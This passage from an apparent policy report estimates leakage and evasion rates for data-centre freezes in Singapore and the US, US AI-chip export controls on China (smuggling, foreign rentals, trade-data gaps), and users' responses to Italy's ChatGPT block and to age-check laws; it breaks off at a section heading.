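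The end date of the restriction is also uncertain, because the conditions that replaced the freeze in 2022 still limit how much developers can build in Singapore. An analyst who treats the restriction as ending in 2022 will count all later construction in Johor as ordinary growth, including the part that would count as leakage if the conditions were a continuation of the freeze.

### The US freezes of 2026

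Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026, most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. Most of these freezes are temporary and give officials time to write rules. Coweta County, Georgia, set a 180-day pause. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those over 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*.

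Nobody keeps an official list of data-centre freezes. A public tracker described in Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* counted 55 active freezes in April and 183 by August. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the number of local freezes above 300. The freezes were spreading quickly, but trackers may also differ in what they include.

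New York's order remains the broadest test of a statewide freeze on all large sites. A developer could stay below its 50-megawatt threshold by building 45 megawatts in New York and the rest elsewhere, or by splitting one large site into several small ones. Splitting would keep the capacity in the state but outside the order. A cluster of new projects just under the threshold would be a sign of such splitting.

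Building data centres has since become harder in two of the states that AlleyWatch expected to take New York's lost capacity. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that Texas stopped issuing some state environmental permits on September 21, and that Oregon extended an earlier freeze to air and water permits on October 9. In November, Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's data-centre capital, paused approvals for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*).

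Leakage from any one freeze should fall as more states adopt them, just as carbon leakage falls in the models when more countries join. Texas matters most because Barkin and colleagues expect it to supply close to 30% of the US capacity added in 2028. A long pause there would close the largest destination for projects that other states turn away. It would also make the effect of New York's freeze harder to isolate, because Texas could no longer serve as an unrestricted state for comparison.

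### Two counts of affected projects

Two widely quoted figures give opposite impressions of how much these restrictions stop.

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | At least 75, "blocked or delayed" | 3, likely delayed |
| Size | About $130 billion | About 2.3 of 21 gigawatts in areas with a freeze |
| Cause | Local opposition of any kind | Formal freezes, leaving out the Texas permit pause |
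| Period | January to March 2026 | October 2026 |

The first comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly count of opposition to data centres. The second comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries. Tom's Hardware reported it in October.

Much of the gap arises because the two groups asked different questions. Data Center Watch includes projects that stalled because of lawsuits, refused planning applications or protests. SemiAnalysis asked only whether a formal freeze would delay construction. If a developer withdrew a project after angry public meetings in a county with no freeze, only Data Center Watch would count it.

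The groups also appear to differ about what counts as a project. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain that SemiAnalysis leaves out announcements that have little chance of becoming data centres. Developers often publicise a site before they have financing, a grid connection or equipment on order. In April 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads to the main Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Texas "phantom". When such a project collapses, SemiAnalysis records no loss, because its forecast never included it.

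Freezes also tend to miss the projects that are likely to go ahead. Four Indiana counties that had enacted freezes by April had no data centres and no projects past early planning. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, but developers had plans for less than 5 megawatts there. Elsewhere a site may already have the permit that the county has stopped issuing, or may not need it until after the freeze ends.

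Dollars and gigawatts are hard to convert into each other. If the $130 billion announced covers only buildings and power equipment, at $10 billion a gigawatt, it would buy 13 gigawatts. If it also covers chips, at $40 billion a gigawatt, it would buy about 3. The second figure is fairly close to SemiAnalysis's 2.3, though the two would still describe different projects.

SemiAnalysis's question is more useful for estimating leakage from a freeze, because the reduction at home should include only what the rule itself prevented. But its answer is probably too low, because a freeze can discourage developers from proposing sites, and a forecast built from known projects can't include those. The answer also depends on private judgements about which projects are real. Both groups sell their detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check either count. SemiAnalysis estimated in September that freezes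 would delay 1.5 gigawatts, and later put the figure at 2.3. Neither estimate includes the Texas pause, which Barkin and colleagues now call the biggest risk to their forecast.

Knuhtsen and colleagues defend their view partly by noting that their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had hardly changed in six months. For data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves, it changed by about 1%. But a steady total doesn't show that restrictions had little local effect. The total would stay the same if freezes stopped nothing, or if they stopped 2 gigawatts and developers built 2 gigawatts elsewhere. The leakage rate is undefined in the first case and 1 in the second, and distinguishing them requires local figures.

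### Delay, cancellation and relocation

"Blocked or delayed" combines outcomes that have very different effects on leakage. A delay reduces capacity only temporarily. Suppose a freeze pushes the opening of a 500-megawatt site from January 2027 to January 2028. The reduction at home is 500 megawatts at the end of 2027 and zero a year later. An analyst can avoid choosing a date by counting megawatt-years, which gives a reduction of 500. Leakage can still occur during the delay if the developer installs the chips it had ordered for the site in another data centre.

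In at least one database, data-centre projects are delayed more often than they are cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancelled projects, while more than a quarter of the 110 due to open in 2025 had been delayed. Many delays are caused by late equipment, bad weather or developers' optimistic schedules rather than policy, so a delay in a county with a freeze is not necessarily an effect of the freeze.

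One of the largest delays shows how strongly a developer can be tied to a site. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to open a campus in southern New Mexico in late 2026. State regulators found that its gas turbines could exceed a pollution limit, so the companies applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land and federal officials ordered a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. The companies have kept the location despite these setbacks, none of which involved a freeze.

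Cancellations are easier to find than relocations, but it is often unclear whether a freeze caused them.

| Project | What happened | Role of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | A court voided the rezoning, and the developer QTS withdrew in July 2026 | None |
| Edgecombe County, North Carolina | Developer dropped a $19.2 billion campus | Officials had discussed a two-year freeze |
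| Citrus County, Florida | Proposal withdrawn in June 2026 | The county had already paused future projects |
| Amazon, Northern Virginia | Company scrapped four planned buildings | None reported |

The details come from All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026), TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026), Espy's *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. In Edgecombe County, residents' objections and nervous investors also contributed, so the mention of a freeze cannot fully explain the outcome.

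None of these accounts identifies a replacement site in another jurisdiction. The clearest reported move is in Utah, where the developer Volition told the city of Spanish Fork that it would not build at its planned location. Daily Herald's *Data center applicant tells Spanish Fork it plans to move project location* (2026) reports that the company was looking at another site in the same city, days after the council had changed its rules to allow the project. This move involved neither a restriction nor a change of jurisdiction. The AI Now Institute warns that developers may respond to a local ban by taking proposals to a neighbouring district with weaker protections, but this is a plausible prediction rather than a measurement.

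The lack of traced moves is weak evidence against leakage. Large developers consider many sites at once, and a developer that loses a site in New York may build a little more at a campus it already owns in Ohio. It would have no reason to announce that the extra construction replaced the lost site, and might not think of it that way. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the biggest technology companies are "routing around the constraints" in ways that trackers of announcements miss. If so, leakage would show up in how much each company builds across all its sites, rather than in what happens to any one project.

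## How much restricted computing still reaches China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit how much computing Chinese companies and the Chinese military can use. The policy's success depends on the evasion rate, which is the share of the restricted computing that they obtain anyway, whether by smuggling chips or by lawful routes such as renting chips in another country.

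The fraction's numerator and denominator are both hard to estimate. Smugglers hide their sales, and cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. No one can observe what Chinese companies would have bought under free trade, and plausible guesses differ widely.

### What the controls cover

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips above certain limits on computing speed and on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for China, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 it sold elsewhere. By May 2026, Chinese customers could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at all. They could buy the H200 only under licences reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, according to King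 (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

Until a new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the controls applied to chips, not to who used them, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Japan much as anyone else could. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued the rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

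The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

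Nearly all the published estimates describe the period before this rule, mostly up to the end of 2025.

### From known cases to a total

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing. It starts by listing cases from indictments and news investigations in which chips disappeared or allegedly went to China. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, through the end of 2025.

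Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 in its data centres. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody has shown that they went to China.

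Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. In a simplified calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, they would add up to 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, gives the total.

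| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full model repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input. Its median for this part of the estimate is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate reproduces nearly all of that range.

There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasons that chip smuggling is more likely to be detected than some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But the calculation depends on the share of chips detected, which can differ from the share of schemes detected. If investigators find large operations more easily than small ones, they could miss three-quarters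 of the schemes and still know about most of the chips. The true total would then be near the bottom of the range.

A second method estimates the same quantity from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 distributors. Suppose 75 of them sold 1,600 chips each in a year, or 120,000 in all. The model's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would put the year's total at about 146,000. The method is weakest on sales per distributor, which the model puts anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

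Averaging the simulated results of the two methods gives the main estimate, a median of 660,000 with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing located in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled in more computing than it bought legally and made at home combined.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two behind it, and its lower end is higher than both of theirs. Averaging narrows a range like this when the errors are independent, because one method's overestimate tends to cancel the other's underestimate. The errors here are unlikely to be independent, because both sets of evidence depend heavily on what journalists found and probably include some of the same chips. A more cautious range would be about 200,000 to 2 million.

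### Why an earlier estimate was lower

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, about a fifth of the later figure. Most of the difference arises because the CNAS estimate covers only 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which allows a closer comparison.

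| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | taken from CNAS | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, the two counts of chips differ by only about a quarter. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate. The rest were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's speed. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as a full H100. For 2025, Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which each have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

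These estimates are consistent with one another, since CNAS's 90% range for 2024, 17,000 to 772,000 chips, is wide enough to contain the entire later range for that year. But they don't confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's count of sellers uses CNAS's assumptions. A single piece of news can also change them substantially, as when the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 chips to 312,000.

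For its one separate check, CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

### Mirror trade statistics

Customs data can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. The exporting and importing countries each record a legal shipment. Comparing their records, a method known as mirror statistics, can reveal goods that only one side reported. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the records for servers, the computers in which AI chips are usually installed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded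 $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there can declare them truthfully, while the exporter has a reason to hide the chips' destination.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the manufacturer's price in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, which would reduce the total to between 90,000 and 120,000. Both figures are well within the estimates above. The gap shouldn't be added to the list of known cases, because Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia and the missing chips may be the same ones.

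The gap also has innocent explanations. The most important is that China records the country where goods were made, while exporters record the country they are shipping to. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resells them on the mainland. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so a gap appears although nobody has broken a rule. CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* notes that trade through Hong Kong had a similar effect on American statistics for years, when US imports from China exceeded the exports that China reported.

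The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. Freight, insurance and timing are too small to explain the sixfold gap between the two countries' figures, but indirect trade in ordinary servers could account for a good part of the gap.

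Prices help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) divided the value of Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. That is typical of a server full of advanced AI chips and far above the price of an ordinary one. The average rose sharply in 2026, and they estimated that such trade was worth about $11 billion or more that year.

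This is stronger evidence than the size of a mirror gap. Nanos and colleagues also report that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China, but they attribute the gap to China recording where goods originate and Taiwan recording where they are sent. The gap shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not which servers needed a licence. Even a high price doesn't prove a violation in 2026, when China was importing some H200s that the US government had approved.

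Nanos and colleagues also state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.1 million of them. The figure is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and it covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's estimate does. Outsiders can't check the figure because much of the data behind it is private.

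Customs records can also understate smuggling. Chips that someone declares as a different product won't appear among servers in either country's figures.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies have rented foreign chips openly and on a large scale. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, is working with a cloud company to install about 36,000 Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. These two deals alone amount to nearly 130,000 H100-equivalents, almost half the total from all known smuggling cases. A company that rents chips can also train its own models on them, which it can't do by buying access to an American chatbot through a reseller.

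In May 2026, Carnegie described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. Whether earlier rentals were legal is now disputed, because the November rule includes statements about earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. The dispute does not affect an evasion rate measured in computing, which counts rented chips whether or not the rentals were legal.

No public source counts these rentals well, so King tried to set upper and lower limits on the total. The world's main suppliers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing leaves 16 million, and also removing what the leading American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. After sorting through the smaller buyers, King arrived at an upper limit of 9 million that anyone could have rented. The lower limit, 670,000, comes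 from deals that journalists have reported.

The upper limit counts what was on the market, and Chinese customers can have used only part of that. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000. But reporters don't hear about every contract, and those they do hear about may be for chips that aren't running yet.

ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips give China about 1 million H100-equivalents of computing, the largest part of the total available to it. To get this figure, it assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster of rented chips and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

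| Source of computing | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The four major American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle is building for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state whose data-centre industry grew during Singapore's freeze on new data centres.

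A companion article from ChinaTalk worked backwards from demand and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors compared numbers only after both had finished, but the match is limited evidence because the second author calls the demand-side method less precise and admits it took much more guesswork. Any demand-side estimate depends heavily on how busy the chips are. Suppose a country's AI work would keep 600,000 H100-equivalents running constantly. If chips do useful work 20% of the time, the country needs 3 million of them, but at 40% it needs 1.5 million.

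Rentals may already be shrinking. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had begun requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% non-Chinese quota. According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have reportedly been trying to sell their chips since the new rule, and banks have paused loans for related projects. An evasion rate calculated for 2025 could therefore be much too high for 2027.

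### An evasion rate under two assumptions

Calculating an evasion rate also requires estimating how many advanced foreign chips China would have acquired by the end of 2025 without controls. One way is to assume that China would have acquired a certain share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. This treats the world total as fixed, which is reasonable during a chip shortage.

About 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If Chinese companies would have had the same share without controls, but all of it in advanced foreign chips, they would have had 2 million H100-equivalents of those chips.

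A higher assumption is that Chinese companies would have bought the same number of chips, but at the world's average speed. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by count, according to Epoch AI's customs analysis, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Its share of computing is lower because many of those chips are weaker. At the average speed, they would have given Chinese companies 18% of the world's computing, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

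The table assumes they would have installed all of these chips at home, so the same denominator applies whether or not rented computing counts.

| Computing obtained despite the controls | Evasion rate if China would have had 2 million | Evasion rate if China would have had 3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, low estimate (290,000) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Smuggled, median (660,000) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Smuggled, high estimate (1.6 million) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
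| Smuggled and rented, medians (1.69 million) | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The leakage rate for smuggling alone is about a third under one assumption and less than a fifth under the other. Including rented chips makes either rate about 2.5 times as high. The largest uncertainty in the table is the amount of undetected smuggling. The rate is more than five times as high with the high estimate as with the low one.

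The demand assumption could matter more than the table suggests, because demand could have been higher than 3.6 million. American buyers have acquired about 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022. If Chinese companies would have acquired half as much as American buyers without the restrictions, the denominator would be 7.2 million, and the combined rate for smuggled and rented chips would fall to 0.23.

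China appears to have strong unmet demand for computing. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a shortage of computing is holding back Chinese AI companies. Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million after a surge. Buyers would not pay a large premium for chips they could easily get, so the price suggests that the controls limit supply, though it doesn't show how many chips get through.

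China's own government also limits imports, which makes it harder to estimate how much computing China would import without US restrictions. It restricted purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile holds nearly as much computing as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing smuggled into China through 2025.

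If Beijing would have limited imports anyway to protect its own chipmakers, a denominator based on what companies wanted to buy is too large, which makes the evasion rate too low. But Beijing may be limiting imports because the American controls convinced it that foreign supply was unreliable. In that case, its limits are partly an effect of the controls, and the counterfactual should exclude them.

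### Huawei's chips and the net effect

Chips that Chinese companies design are substitutes for restricted chips rather than a way of evading the controls, but they affect how much computing the controls take away from China overall. Huawei supplies almost 80% of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's table, and Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller companies supply most of the rest.

Huawei has only recently become an important supplier of AI chips in China. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But by ChinaTalk's count, Huawei has supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents since early 2024, more than all the foreign chips China has imported legally.

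That comparison uses each manufacturer's stated arithmetic speed, which ChinaTalk cautions Chinese chips may not reach in practice. Developers have preferred Nvidia for training. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Comparing arithmetic speed also undervalues the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for answering users' queries.

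Huawei is also unlikely to replace the missing imports soon. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than ByteDance's planned cluster of B200s in Malaysia would provide.

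These figures give a rough estimate of the controls' net effect. If China would have had 3.6 million H100-equivalents of advanced foreign chips without the controls, and obtained 1.69 million by smuggling and renting, the controls denied it 1.91 million. Chinese companies made up about 400,000 of that with the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to satisfy the rules, leaving a shortfall of about 1.51 million.

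The net reduction in China's computing depends on how many of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips Chinese companies would have made without the controls. It was 1.51 million H100-equivalents if they would have made all of them anyway, and about 600,000 if they would have made none. The actual figure is probably in between, because Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave that industry customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

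The lower assumption is that China would have acquired 2 million H100-equivalents without the controls. The same calculation then implies that the controls increased China's computing, by about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the first case and almost 1 million in the second. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' complaints of shortages. Either the estimates of smuggling and renting are too high or China would have acquired more than 2 million without the controls. Both explanations mean that the true evasion rate is lower than the 0.84 in the table.

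## What users do when a chatbot or model is blocked

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns. Because the block was sudden and neighbouring countries kept access, it remains the cleanest natural experiment on what happens when people lose a chatbot.

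### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They report that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

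The 50% figure comes from a single measure, the chance that a developer published a release (a version of a program ready for others to download) on a given day. On average, about 24 developers in 1,000 published one each day, and the estimated fall was 12 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 22, so the fall could be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Even for them, three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

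Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before and four after the block began. The 50% fall is no longer among the main results. On an average day, about 23% of developers did some productive work on the site. The block did not significantly change that share, and the confidence interval rules out a relative fall of more than about 4%.

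The new paper instead reports different effects on two groups. Less experienced developers, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more and better code for a few days. Experienced developers closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that make up much of a project's routine work.

| Developers | Outcome on a given day | Average level | Estimated change | Corrected p-value |
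|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | Did any productive work | 23.4% | +1.9 points | 0.18 |
| Less experienced | Share of proposed code changes accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 points | below 0.01 |
| Experienced | Closed an issue | 2.0% | −0.8 points | 0.11 |
| All | Closed an issue | 1.4% | −0.5 points | 0.08 |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. The paper examines ten outcomes in four overlapping groups, and a couple of those 40 tests will look significant by chance. After the correction, the improvement in less experienced developers' code quality is still clear. The evidence that their output rose is weaker, with a p-value of 0.085 under the most favourable of three definitions. The experienced developers' decline does not pass the usual significance threshold. It appears again when the researchers compare people working on the same project, but they did not apply the correction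 there.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer programmers lost time because they struggled to spot ChatGPT's mistakes, but also note that the chatbot may just have distracted them. The result describes the ChatGPT of early 2023, and a block today would remove far more capable tools.

### Location-hiding tools as a proxy

Both papers also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. They used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, a method called synthetic control. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor, a network that also conceals location, rose by about 9% for one type of connection but barely changed for the standard type.

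These figures suggest that some people tried to keep using ChatGPT, but they don't show how many. Google scores searches relative to a peak of 100, so 52 points can't be converted into a number of people. Someone may search for a VPN once and then use it for weeks, so searches can fall while evasion continues. Others may have read about the block in the news and searched out of curiosity. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use.

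Neither paper measures the share of ChatGPT's Italian users who kept using it during the block, and the coding data can't be used to work it out. The block covered only ChatGPT, so developers could still use other tools, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Suppose 300 developers used ChatGPT before the block. If 270 of them kept using it by hiding their location, the evasion rate is 0.9. If all 300 switched to another AI tool, the rate is 0, but the amount of code they write could be the same in both cases.

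### What age-check laws reveal

Researchers have measured that share for pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked visitors from most of those states instead of complying. Two of its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Residents therefore lost a popular service but still had close substitutes, much as Italians did.

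In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026), Brown, Davis and Pope used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans who had installed tracking software. The company that runs the panel knows roughly where its members live, so the researchers could see visits to a blocked site from a restricted state even when the visitor's connection appeared to come from elsewhere. Because the laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare states with and without restrictions in the same weeks.

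| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the top 25 sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Were already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The restrictions affected 50 hours of use, and 30 of those hours continued, so the evasion rate is 0.6. For leakage, sites that ignored the laws count as outside the laws' reach. Use of the restricted sites fell by 20 hours and use of the others rose by 10, so the leakage rate is 10/20, or 0.5.

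An analyst who located users by their network addresses would attribute the 30 hours of VPN use to other states, so use of the restricted sites would appear to fall by 50 hours instead of 20. Leakage to unrestricted sites would appear to be 0.2, and total use would appear to fall by 40% instead of 10%. Remote prescribing of abortion pills raised the same problem of whose location to count.

The panel covers only adult volunteers, 87% of the devices are desktop computers, and the software doesn't record private browsing windows. The evasion rate may also differ for chatbots. People with years of stored conversations have more reason to stay with a chatbot than visitors have to stay with a free video site. But many people use chatbots at work, and Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that employers often prohibit location-hiding software.

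Studies of search data agree on the direction of these effects but are a poor guide to their size. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that three months after the laws, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51%, while those for XVideos had risen by 48.1% and those for VPNs by 23.6%. The percentages for the two sites have different bases, so dividing 48.1 by 51 to get 0.94 does not measure leakage. Members of the browsing panel spent about 1 minute a week on Pornhub and 0.67 minutes on XVideos. If searches followed the same proportions, the rise for XVideos would offset 63% of the fall for Pornhub.

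Even 0.63 is about three times the 0.2 that network addresses would show in the panel. The two studies cover different sites, but a likely reason for the difference is that people search Google for a site's name when they are new to it and go there directly once they know it. A wave of newcomers would then raise searches more than it raises use. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between searches for the two sites and estimates of their traffic. These strong correlations show only that searches and visits rise and fall together, so a 48% rise in searches could still accompany a 15% rise in visits.

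Estimates of website traffic are closer to actual use. The United Kingdom required age checks from July 2025, and *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, tracks 58 sites before and after. Average daily visitors fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at those that didn't. Although the average was stable, 10 of the 17 sites without checks grew, one of them from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Ofcom concludes that the checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector.

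Visit counts can also exaggerate leakage, because a person who tries five sites counts as five visitors. In Ofcom's separate tracking of children aged 8 to 14, 87% of visits to these sites lasted less than 30 seconds. Many seemed to move quickly between sites, possibly looking for one without a check. After a chatbot block, people might also open several rivals and settle on one, or give up. Completed queries or time spent would measure leakage better than visits.

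State age-check laws also caused negative leakage, in which a rule in one state leads companies to restrict access in another. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check software on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, which require it, and on more than 500 in New York, which does not. Most of those 500 appear to be sites that other states' laws cover.

### Bounds from indirect data

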